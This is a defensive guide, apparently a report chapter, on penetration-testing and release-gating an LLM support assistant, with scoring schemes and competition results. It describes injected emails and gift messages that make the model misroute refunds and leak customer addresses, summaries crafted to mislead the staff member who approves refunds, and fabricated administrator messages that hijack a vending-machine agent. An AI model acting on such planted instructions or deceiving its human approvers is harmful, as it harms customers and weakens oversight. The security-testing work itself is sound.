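According to NeuralTrust, testers in the persistence phase check whether a compromise can outlast one chat session, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether an attacker can push the system into restricted actions. The support assistant keeps no memory between emails, but a gift message stays on its order, and any instructions in it come back into the prompt whenever the customer asks about that order. The testers should also try to influence the employee who approves larger refunds, for instance by getting the model to write them a misleading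 summary.

Then they work out the impact. If the average order costs £25, the shop's £500 daily limit on automatic refunds stops the attack after 20 orders, so an attacker could obtain about 20 strangers' addresses and cost the shop £500 each day. The team set that limit to protect money, but it also reduces how many addresses an attacker can obtain. Oathout and colleagues measure the harm in a model's answer by what the user would still have to supply. By that measure, this attack is worrying, because the attacker needs only a customer account and one recent order number.

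### What a usable finding contains

The report must give a developer who wasn't at the test enough detail to repeat the attack, understand why it matters and know when the flaw is fixed. For the leaked address, it might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version | The release candidate's code version, system prompt, model version and settings, and which filters were on |
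| Full input | The whole email, the account that sent it, and the state of both orders beforehand |
| Attempts and successes | 40 emails; the model requested the wrong refund 11 times, the code paid all 11, and 7 replies contained the address |
| Consequence | Any customer can obtain about 20 strangers' names and addresses a day and cause £500 in wrong refunds |
| Suggested fix | The refund tool checks that the order is on the sender's account, and the receipt contains only the amount |
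| Retest | The version, date and result, left blank until someone has done it |

Inexperienced testers often leave out the number of attempts. In this example, 7 of 40 emails (17.5%) leaked the address. A developer who tries the email once has a more than 80% chance of seeing no leak, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. Difficulty reproducing attacks is common. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a public competition and found that many failed the second time, even on the model where they had first succeeded.

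With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 33%. NeuralTrust also lists pass@k, which here would be the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If ten independent emails each have a 17.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 85%. That figure probably gives the shop's managers a better idea of the danger than the 17.5%.

For the retest, a developer replaces the model with a stand-in that requests a refund on another customer's £25 order, and checks once that the code blocks it. The testers send the original email another 40 times. The model may still request the wrong refund about as often as before, which is fine as long as the code blocks every such request and no address appears. The testers should also check every other tool that takes an order number, since the developer may have made the same mistake there.

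NeuralTrust describes remediation as pairing each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and adding the attack to the pipeline as a regression test. For example, the shop could set up an alert that fires whenever the refund tool rejects an order because it belongs to the wrong account. Honest emails should rarely cause that, so even a few alerts in one day would be worth investigating.

### When to test, and what to show the testers

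Shashwat, Hahn and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Preliminary Study on Using Large Language Models in Software Pentesting* that penetration testing often comes near the end of development. They add that testers and developers often work separately, and that testers rarely have time to go through the code line by line, so they tend to test what they already know about.

Suppose the shop's test ends on a Thursday and the launch is the following Monday. The developers can add the ownership check in an afternoon. But if the testers report that the model call that reads emails should have no access to tools, the team would need weeks to redesign the assistant. Because the team has already announced the launch date, it will probably add a strongly worded instruction to the system prompt and launch on schedule.

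Splitting up the work avoids some of this. One tester can spend a day on the design and another on the first version with working tools, while the team can still change how the tools connect. The main test comes when the features are finished but several weeks remain before release, and a short retest covers the release candidate. The early work doesn't replace the main test, because the product keeps changing. For example, the receipt that leaked the address didn't exist when the team wrote its threat model.

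The shop plans to have the testers act as outsiders with an email account and no inside knowledge. This is realistic, except that a real outside attacker may spend five months on the attack instead of five days. Inside knowledge makes up for some of the missing time. A tester who can read the refund function will see the missing check within minutes, while an outsider has to guess at it from the application's replies. The shop should give its testers the source code, system prompt, tool descriptions and logs of every tool call. They also need at least two customer accounts to test whether one can be used to attack the other.

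It also helps to let testers switch off individual defences. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI's team versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and disabled selected protections so that they could probe parts of the system separately. The shop can't remove the guardrails from somebody else's model, but it can turn off its own email filter for a day to see what an attacker could do after getting past it. The testers should then repeat each attack as an outsider with all defences on, and report both results. An attack that works only with the filter off is still worth fixing, but less urgent.

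### People compared with automation

A team with a limited budget will want to know whether people find more than tools do. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking LLMs. Over 400 days, 1,674 users tried 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret. Users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with any automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

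The gap is large, but users chose their own method. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41.1% never solved anything, so the manual group includes many people who typed a few prompts and left. People who write a script are probably more skilled and more determined. The labelling adds to the problem, because early quitters were almost certain to count as manual. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two LLMs for the less obvious ones.

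They also point out that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard. This doesn't seem to explain the gap, since automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on some of those only one or two users succeeded with it.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. This is sensible, but their success rates don't really support it. Users who only automated solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%, perhaps because people mixed methods when one wasn't working. Individual cases support the advice better. One user got a secret in 12 attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. An automated session needed 614 attempts, more than most people would make by hand, to extract a hidden database table, and succeeded with a slightly misspelled table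 name.

Public competitions give a better idea of what skilled people can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model on every kind of behaviour they targeted. Indirect injections, hidden in data that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. This isn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own targets and methods, but it is a good reason for the shop's testers to spend time on gift messages as well as emails.

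Dziemian and colleagues describe a later round with a harder task, because in most scenarios the agent's reply also had to show no sign of the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are per attempt, while those of Zou and colleagues are per session, so comparing them would exaggerate any progress.

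A few participants had an outsized influence on the results. One wrote a set of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that which testers a company hires may matter more than how many. The contest also made attacks easier in some ways, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study multi-turn attacks.

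All of these models are now old, and the competitions have continued. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also lists a three-week bug bounty on production agents, which should be closer to the shop's situation than tests with simulated tools. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models.

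The scenarios from late 2025 were also used to compare people more directly with AI attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist. They removed the contestants' attacks from the scenarios and had AI attackers write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the people when it had to write its attack without trying it on the target first. It did better when it could experiment, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the people.

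This is stronger evidence for automation than the Crucible data, because people and GPT-Red attacked the same model in the same scenarios. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every case, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red might write a more persuasive email than either of the shop's testers, but the comparison didn't test whether it would have found the receipt, because the researchers had already fixed the goal and the place where the attacker's text would go.

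An older objection is that automated attackers lack variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* said that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many different models partly to avoid this, and they report diverse attacks. Other teams should still check that their attacks vary. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated. A report to the shop should group attacks by cause, so that 300 emails exploiting one missing check count as one finding.

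### Microsoft's experience

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT, a tool its testers use heavily, because the growing number and scope of the company's AI products made fully manual testing impractical. In the cases they describe, such as the outdated video tool, testers looked at the whole product as well as the model's answers. But this is one company's account of its own work, and it doesn't compare people and tools on the same product, so it can't show how to divide a budget between them.

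*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, July 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. Regional experts seem a good choice because one of the team's earlier attacks relied on a language with little training data. Showing how much the programme adds would require comparing what insiders and outsiders find in the same product.

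### AI agents as penetration testers

An AI agent can also do the job of a penetration tester, using tools to explore a system, choose an attack and adapt when it fails. Results from 2025 are already a poor guide to how well agents do this, so it would be a mistake to rule them out because they were weak testers a year or two ago. According to Oathout and colleagues, models could complete 9% of the UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2 December 2026), Kovacs reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the institute had built.

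GPT-Red's attack on a vending machine is closer to the shop's case. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Its message contained fabricated data that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. As with the shop's refund tool, the problem seems to be that the model accepted a false claim and the surrounding code didn't check it.

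Agents still benefit from human guidance. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared autonomous and human-guided AI attacks on live targets and found that both reduced the expertise needed for an attack, but neither eliminated it. Autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. Noise hardly matters when the aim is to find vulnerabilities in a test environment. In red teaming, however, the shop may also want to know whether its staff would notice an intruder, and an agent that sets off every alarm would make the shop's monitoring look better than it is.

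None of these results compares an agent with a human tester on the same LLM application and the same budget, which is the comparison the shop would most like to see. It could get a rough answer by giving an agent and a human tester the deliberately weakened copy of its assistant and comparing the flaws they find. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation can limit the opportunities to strengthen human testing. If agents do all the easy work, junior testers may never get the practice they need to check what the agents report.

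Controlling an agent may be harder than getting it to find flaws. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or auditable behaviour. A human tester who reaches the edge of the agreed scope can phone the client, whereas an agent may carry on unless an external control stops it.

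An agent that tests an LLM application can itself be vulnerable to the attack it is testing. T Y and Nath (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that these agents read text from systems an adversary may control and turn their own output directly into commands, whereas most existing guardrails are designed for chatbots under human supervision. If a prankster has left instructions in a help-centre comment, the testing agent may use its hacking tools to follow them. The shop should therefore confine the agent to the test environment and log every command. A person should approve any action outside the agreed list and reproduce each finding before a developer works on it.

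## Deciding whether a version may be released

When the testers hand in their report, the shop has thousands of automated results, a list of findings and a launch date it has already announced. Someone has to decide whether to release this version to customers. If the team hasn't already agreed how serious a flaw must be to stop the launch, it will probably release the version to meet the date.

A release gate is the point at which a team decides whether to release, hold or reject a version, using criteria it set beforehand. The gate also requires evidence about the exact version due for release, a record of the decision and a list of exceptions. An exception is a criterion that the version failed but someone waived, and the record gives that person's name and reason.

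Microsoft's *security bug bar sample* shows how criteria can be set before any flaws are found, by sorting types of flaw into severity classes. A flaw in a security feature, such as a way to turn off a firewall without telling the user, is rated "Important" by default. A team can change the rating, but it has to argue against a default that was set before a launch depended on it.

In the NIST profile, defining the criteria is task PO.4.1, and collecting and safeguarding the evidence is task PO.4.2, which Booth and colleagues rate Low. That seems too low for an LLM application. A team that loses the log of an ordinary test can rerun it and get the same result, but an attack that worked once in 300 tries may not work in the next 300.

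### Rates and absolute criteria

A rate criterion sets a maximum attack success rate, such as "fewer than 1% of attack emails get the application to make a false promise". An absolute criterion allows no successes, such as "no known path leads from untrusted text to an irreversible action". The right choice for a risk depends on how the harm adds up, who controls the number of attempts, and what a team can check.

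For some errors, the total harm is roughly proportional to how often they occur. If the assistant wrongly promises a customer a longer returns period, the shop loses perhaps £25 or writes an apology. Halving the rate of such errors roughly halves the loss, so the shop can work out what rate it can afford and set a limit.

Other harms are unacceptable even once. If the assistant emails a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can't undo it. The shop therefore has to consider the chance that at least one attack succeeds, which rises with each attempt, and the attacker decides how many to make. Showing that the success rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 test emails without a successful attack, and even that rate is too high if an attacker can send 1,000 emails. Unless code limits the number of attempts, the shop can't realistically demonstrate a low enough rate.

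But an absolute criterion is useful only if somebody can check whether it is met. That is possible for the order lookup, but not for the model's response to every email. A team that required the model never to follow an instruction in an email would either never release anything or quietly stop applying the criterion.

Absolute criteria therefore suit irreversible harms that code can prevent, and rate criteria suit tolerable harms that come from what the model writes. Neither suits a case where a customer asks whether a gas heater that smells of burning is safe to use. A wrong answer could kill someone, and no check in the code can tell a wrong answer from a right one. The shop should keep the assistant away from such questions, for instance by having a person answer every email from a customer who has bought a gas appliance.

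The word "known" weakens the absolute criterion, because a team can meet it by not looking. The shop knew of no such path until the testers found the receipt with another customer's address in it. The criterion should therefore specify the search the team must make, such as tracing every tool in the configuration and having a stand-in for the model request each forbidden action.

### Rating a flaw that works only sometimes

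Many gates depend on severity, for example by blocking any version with a flaw rated High. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) bases the score on how an attack works and what it damages, assuming a reasonable worst case and an attacker who knows the flaw perfectly. The shop therefore can't lower a score by arguing that an outsider would never guess how the refund tool works.

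CVSS has almost no way to record how often an attack succeeds. Its Attack Complexity metric covers the security measures an attacker has to get around, and FIRST states that it does not reflect the time or number of attempts needed. The Attack Requirements metric comes closer, but its only values are None and Present. Present includes attacks that depend on lucky timing and may need several attempts. An assessor could rate a prompt injection as Present, but an attack that works half the time would get the same value as one that works once in 5,000 tries.

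Organisations may also score the same flaw differently because they interpret the criteria differently, as *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes. EchoLeak, for example, received both 9.3 and 7.5. The shop's managers will ask first about the number of customers affected and the money lost. CVSS leaves out both, and FIRST expects each organisation to consider them separately.

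The main alternative for AI is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which adjusts a CVSS score for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and the security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026. The formula is:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and non-determinism, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

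Suppose the leaked address has a base score of 5.3, which is Medium, and the assistant's factors add up to 4.5, including a full point for non-determinism. The testers have demonstrated the attack and nothing stops it, so the result is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 7.4, which is High. If the assistant behaved the same way every time, the factors would add up to 3.5 and the score would be 6.9, which is Medium. An attack that works every time would therefore be rated lower than one that works only sometimes.

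OWASP argues that even tested mitigations can't fully account for non-deterministic behaviour, which is a fair reason for caution. But the formula doesn't include a measured success rate, so AIVSS doesn't solve the problem that CVSS has. It also separates findings poorly. All ten of OWASP's worked examples, none of which has any mitigation, score 7.1 or higher, while strong mitigations reduce even a 10 to 6.7. A team whose gate blocks High findings could therefore pass any flaw by judging its mitigations strong, although OWASP requires evidence for that claim.

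The list of factors is more useful than the score. In one example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP concludes that the team should restrict what the assistant can do, because patching the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk.

Microsoft uses a simpler severity classification for AI systems, which rates a prompt injection mainly by its consequence. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but gives no scale for it. The leaked address is Critical by this standard, so the same flaw can be Medium, High or Critical depending on the rating system.

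The shop could start from the consequence, as Microsoft does, and then work out the chance that an attacker succeeds within the number of attempts the system allows. The testers' email leaked an address in 7 of 40 attempts. If code limits each account to five emails a day, an attacker with one account has a 62% chance of success in a day. For an attack that succeeds 0.2% of the time, the same limit keeps the daily chance to 1% with one account, but an attacker with 200 accounts would have an 86% chance. A low success rate justifies lowering a rating only if something reliably limits the number of attempts.

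### A quality gate over 38 runs

There is little published evidence on how release gates for LLM applications work in practice. The most detailed case is in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), which covers an eight-agent marketing-analytics assistant before its first external launch. For four weeks, each change merged into the main code triggered a set of test conversations. The study covers 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases.

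The main test set grew from 59 scenarios to 133 as the team added real conversations, earlier failures and invented attacks. The scenarios included ordinary tasks, long conversations, trick questions about features that didn't exist, and attacks. In one attack, the user told the assistant that it was now a database administrator and should print a secret key.

| Measure | Needed to pass | Automatic rejection | Range over the 38 runs |
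| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept in long research conversations | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | Not stated | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Replies that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

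A version that met all five thresholds got PROMOTE. If any measure fell below 70% of its target, the result was ROLLBACK, and anything in between was HOLD, which meant that engineers had to look at it. (Anyone copying the published pseudocode should correct it first. It treats higher figures as better for all five measures, including response time, so it would reject a version for being too fast.)

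The gate returned 36 PROMOTE decisions, 2 ROLLBACK and no HOLD. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the replies that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the citation measure, both rejected builds would have passed. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions. No run missed any threshold except the one for citations, so the other four measures never affected a decision.

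Maiorano describes the two rejected builds as severe failures and points out that the full gate let none through. This claim is partly circular, because a build counted as a severe failure if it scored below the rejection line on the gate's own measure. Nobody independently checked whether any of the 36 promoted builds had a serious fault.

As a check on individual conversations, two people and an LLM judge assessed 60 test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of the cases and passed 40. Maiorano measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The judge and the gate agreed on 63% of cases, for a kappa of 0.13. The gate's agreement with the people was also low, with a kappa of 0.17 for one and 0.00 for the other. The judge's kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the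 other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.36.

Maiorano attributes the low agreement to the gate and the judge checking for different things. Of the 20 cases that the gate failed, 16 were replies that took too long and 4 were conversations that went to the wrong agent, and neither fault is visible in the text. This is a reasonable explanation for why the judge accepted 13 of them. The disagreement in the other direction is less reassuring, because the judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features and replies that broke off.

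### The same gate as a security gate

A version can meet a 95% safety threshold even if one attack in twenty succeeds. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. For healthcare, Maiorano suggests raising the threshold to 99%, at which an attacker would need about 100 attempts for the same chance. A version is rejected automatically only if more than a third of the safety tests fail. A pass rate also gives every failure equal weight, so a stolen refund counts the same as a rude reply.

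The safety pass rate was oddly constant. It was 97% in every run with 59 or 86 scenarios, 98% in every run with 88, and 96% in every run with 106. The builds changed and the model's output varies, so the rate should have moved a little between runs of the same size. Perhaps the same few tests failed every time and nobody fixed the cause, or the measure hardly depended on the build. Either way, the gate promoted those versions with the failures still in them.

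Maiorano also provides a separate safety figure for the adversarial tests alone, which suggests that the gate's figure covered other tests too. If it did, a version could score well despite a serious problem. With 20 attacks among 133 scenarios, 5 successful attacks would still leave a pass rate of 96% if every other scenario passed.

Maiorano set both thresholds at 80% based on the system's performance before the study, when it completed about 92–95% of tasks and cited sources in 88–95% of the cases that needed them. This is a sensible way to detect a version that is worse than the last one, but it can't show that either version is secure. For a security gate, the shop has to base its thresholds on the loss it can tolerate.

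All of this comes from one author studying one system, with test questions written by the team that built it, and Maiorano acknowledges that the results may not transfer. The shop can still borrow the structure. The rules were fixed before each run, versions that failed narrowly went to human review, versions that failed badly were rejected automatically, and every failure became a new test.

### A gate for the support assistant

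The shop's gate could fit in one table.

| Criterion | Kind | Evidence | If the version fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code blocks every refund and lookup on another customer's order, whatever the model requests | Absolute | Tests with a stand-in for the model; a review of every tool | Reject |
| No known path from an email, gift message or article sends one customer's data to another | Absolute | Threat model, list of tools, testers' report | Reject |
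| Fewer than 1% of attack emails obtain a false promise, counting the upper confidence bound | Rate | 1,000 attempts, with a person checking the flagged replies | Hold |
| The model requests a wrong refund in fewer than 5% of attacks with hidden instructions | Rate | Nightly run, including variations the developers haven't seen | Hold |
| No serious finding is still open, even if no other criterion covers it | Absolute | Testers' report, with retests on this exact version | Hold |

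The fourth criterion is only an early warning, since code should block the wrong refunds anyway.

A version that passes every check could be released without a meeting. In a note on PO.4.1, Booth and colleagues suggest that organisations consider requiring a person's review and approval for security checks beyond risk-based thresholds. The shop could set its threshold at £500, the most it can lose to automatic refunds in a day. A named person would then have to approve any change that could raise this figure, any new tool and any exception. OWASP makes a similar distinction, with a small release committee for high-risk agents and a shorter route for the rest.

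Suppose the testers' report on the release candidate contains three serious findings. Because of the first, the leaked address, the version fails the first two criteria, so the shop rejects it. A developer makes the testers' suggested fixes, and the new version passes the retest. On their own, the 40 clean emails in the retest would show only that the attack's success rate is probably below about 7%. The shop can release the new version because the code no longer gives the model an address to leak.

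The second finding concerns refunds above £50, which an employee has to approve. The employee sees the original email, the order record and the model's summary. In 9 of 30 attempts, the testers got the model to write that a colleague had already inspected the damage, and the employee tended to believe it. Rewording the system prompt might bring this down to 2 in 30, which is still too many for the largest refunds. The shop therefore restricts the feature by launching it without summaries. If 20 such requests arrive a day and each takes an extra minute to read, this adds 20 minutes of work a day.

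The third finding is that the assistant grants refunds for false claims. The testers claimed that undamaged kettles had arrived broken, and it refunded them 18 times out of 20. The refunds were within the limit and went to the card used for the order, so the code worked as intended. The shop could ask for a photograph, but this would annoy honest customers, and dishonest ones could make a convincing fake with an image generator. The shop decides to accept the risk.

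What remains after fixes and safeguards is the residual risk. Accepting it should take more than saying "fine" in a meeting, and the shop could use a short written procedure:

1. Describe in a sentence who could do what. Here, a customer can get a refund on their own order by lying.
2. Estimate the likely loss and the worst case. If the assistant pays 20 refunds a day averaging £25, and one in 20 is dishonest, the shop loses about £9,000 a year. The daily limit keeps the worst case to about £180,000.
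3. List the alternatives and why the shop turned them down.
4. Name the person who accepts the risk, who needs authority over the money at stake.
5. Set an end date, perhaps in three months, and an event that ends the acceptance sooner, such as claims for damage doubling within a week.

The shop can accept this risk because the money it would lose is its own. It would have much less right to accept the risk of leaking a customer's address, even at a very low rate, because customers would be harmed without having agreed to that risk.

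### Objections to gates

Maiorano's figures suggest that the automated part of a gate needn't cause the delays developers often complain about. The median run took less than seven minutes, the runs with 133 scenarios took about 13 minutes, and each extra scenario added about six seconds. At that speed, the shop's 1,000 nightly emails would take 100 minutes. But no version in the study got HOLD, so the study doesn't show how long people take to investigate a borderline result, which is where most of the delay is likely to arise.

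Fixing and retesting the address leak might delay the shop's launch by two or three days. That delay matters, but much less than having to tell customers that strangers have their addresses. The complaint is stronger when the waiting version is itself a security fix, because the flawed version stays live until the new one passes. In an emergency, the shop could run only the tests that use a stand-in for the model, which take minutes, then release the fix and complete the other tests afterwards. It should record this as an exception.

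The other common objection is that once developers know the criteria, they will tune the product to the tests. Maiorano replies that the share of completed tasks fell as the test set grew, whereas tuning should have kept it steady or raised it. The individual runs leave more room for doubt. The share dropped each time the team enlarged the main set, but at four of the five sizes it ended higher than it began: it went from 94.2% to 98.8% over nine runs with 86 scenarios, from 95.5% to 100% over four with 88, from 93.4% to 99.1% over eight with 106, and from 95.5% to 98.5% over two with 133. (With 59 scenarios it began and ended at 100%, and in three runs with a separate set of 83 it stayed at 96.4%.) The product may have been improving, or the team may have been fitting it to the scenarios it could see. Distinguishing the two requires tests that the developers haven't seen, so the shop keeps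 some of its attack variations hidden.

Tuning is much less of a worry with absolute criteria. A developer who wants the refund code to refuse a stand-in's requests for other people's orders more or less has to add the ownership check the shop wants. The threshold of a rate criterion is easier to tamper with. If tests the night before the launch show that the assistant makes false promises in 1.4% of attacks, someone is likely to suggest raising the limit to 2%. The shop should treat any such change as an exception and record the old limit, the new one and who asked for the change.

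## When a system must be assessed again

Six weeks after the launch, customers are using a different version of the assistant from the one the release gate approved, although nobody at the shop has changed its code. The model provider has updated its model, and an employee has added 40 articles to the help centre. Researchers have also published a new kind of injection.

An LLM application has to be assessed again before any change that could alter its behavior, not just before new code goes live, as is usual for ordinary software. This includes changes to the model, system prompt, settings, documents and tools. A newly published attack can also make an old test result much less reassuring, even if the application hasn't changed.

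*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security-relevant events, especially for applications with access to tools or private data, and the support assistant has access to both. The survey also lists safety regression testing and "update-aware red teaming" as open problems, so a team shouldn't expect a settled method.

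### What to test again

In PW.8.2, Booth and colleagues recommend retesting AI models after retraining or adding new data sources. This leaves out several other changes. A workable general rule is that a result carries over if nothing it depended on has changed. Tests that use a stand-in for the model never call the real one, so a new model can't affect them. An attack success rate depends on the model, the system prompt, the filters and the retrieved text, so it may no longer hold if any of these changes.

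| Change | Test again | Carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Saved attacks, a new adaptive attack, ordinary customer tasks, the judge's error rates | Tests with a stand-in; code review |
| Retrained fraud filter | The new training data; the share of fraudulent emails the filter catches | Tests of the refund code |
| Edited system prompt | Saved attacks, including those the developers haven't seen; ordinary tasks | Tests with a stand-in; checks on where the model came from |
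| New documents or data source | Who can write to the source and who may read it; attacks planted in it | Tests with a stand-in |
| New tool or permission | Threat model and design review; every forbidden action, using a stand-in; attacks on the whole assistant | Unit tests of unchanged tools |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the assistant | All earlier results, as evidence about older attacks only |

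A new model version may also require changes to the threat model, so Booth and colleagues suggest updating it periodically. For example, if the new model can read images and the old one couldn't, an attacker could now hide instructions in a photograph of a broken kettle.

Even minor-looking edits to the system prompt can have large effects. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that it largely fixed some weaknesses, including in child safety, by updating the system prompt of its chat service, claude.ai. Another edit could presumably bring them back. A company that uses the model with its own system prompt also can't assume it has the fix.

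A routine edit, such as a correction to the opening hours, does not require retesting the whole assistant. A script can search the new text for hidden characters, and the nightly run can use the current index. A new source, such as customers' product reviews, needs more work because strangers can write to it. The survey advises testing index updates for permission errors as well as poisoning. A permission error could, for example, let an internal article on how staff recognise false claims into the index, and the assistant might then quote it to a customer.

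Adding a tool justifies more retesting than any other change. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat but did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. If the shop lets its assistant open couriers' websites to track parcels, its test results for emails are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle instructions on those pages.

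A new attack can be as much a reason to reassess a system as a change to the application. *IterInject* (2026) reports that a benchmark's own prompts almost never succeeded against four models, while its method succeeded between 33% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. But an earlier automated method had already reached 91.5% on the most vulnerable model, slightly more than the new one. A team that only replays fixed attacks therefore has more reason to worry about such a paper than a team that already tests with a strong adaptive attacker.

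### How much security changes between model versions

Teams could do less reassessment if newer models were always at least as secure as older ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested this on three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model tried to get each request answered in two ways, by searching through many rewordings with the target's replies as a guide and by making one attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

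| Model | Both methods | Search | One attempt at persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 8.52% | 3.00% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 5.02% | 0.42% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 8.75% | 7.63% |

Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, but the next point release, Fable 5.1, lost all of that gain. Persuasion worked on 33 requests with Fable 5 and on 597 with Fable 5.1. However, the success rate of search on child-safety requests fell from about 10% to 5.5%. Franco concludes that a team shouldn't reuse an old assessment for a new release.

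The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both methods, but the newer model might just be better at persuasion. Franco hasn't run it against Fable 5, which would settle this. The study's percentages also don't apply to refunds, because it tested jailbreaks without the filters and system prompts of a finished product.

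The same family of models may have become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, although an automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall. Anthropic applied its Mythos 5 results to Fable 5 as well. If the 5.1 results also carry over from Mythos to Fable, the same update made the model easier to jailbreak but harder to hijack through a document. The shop would mostly benefit from that change, but a company running a chatbot for teenagers might not.

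A model's size does not reliably indicate how well it resists attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. A team that moved from GPT-5-Nano to GPT-5 for better answers would have roughly tripled its attack success rate. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. After an update, a team should check that its tests still finish before it trusts a low rate.

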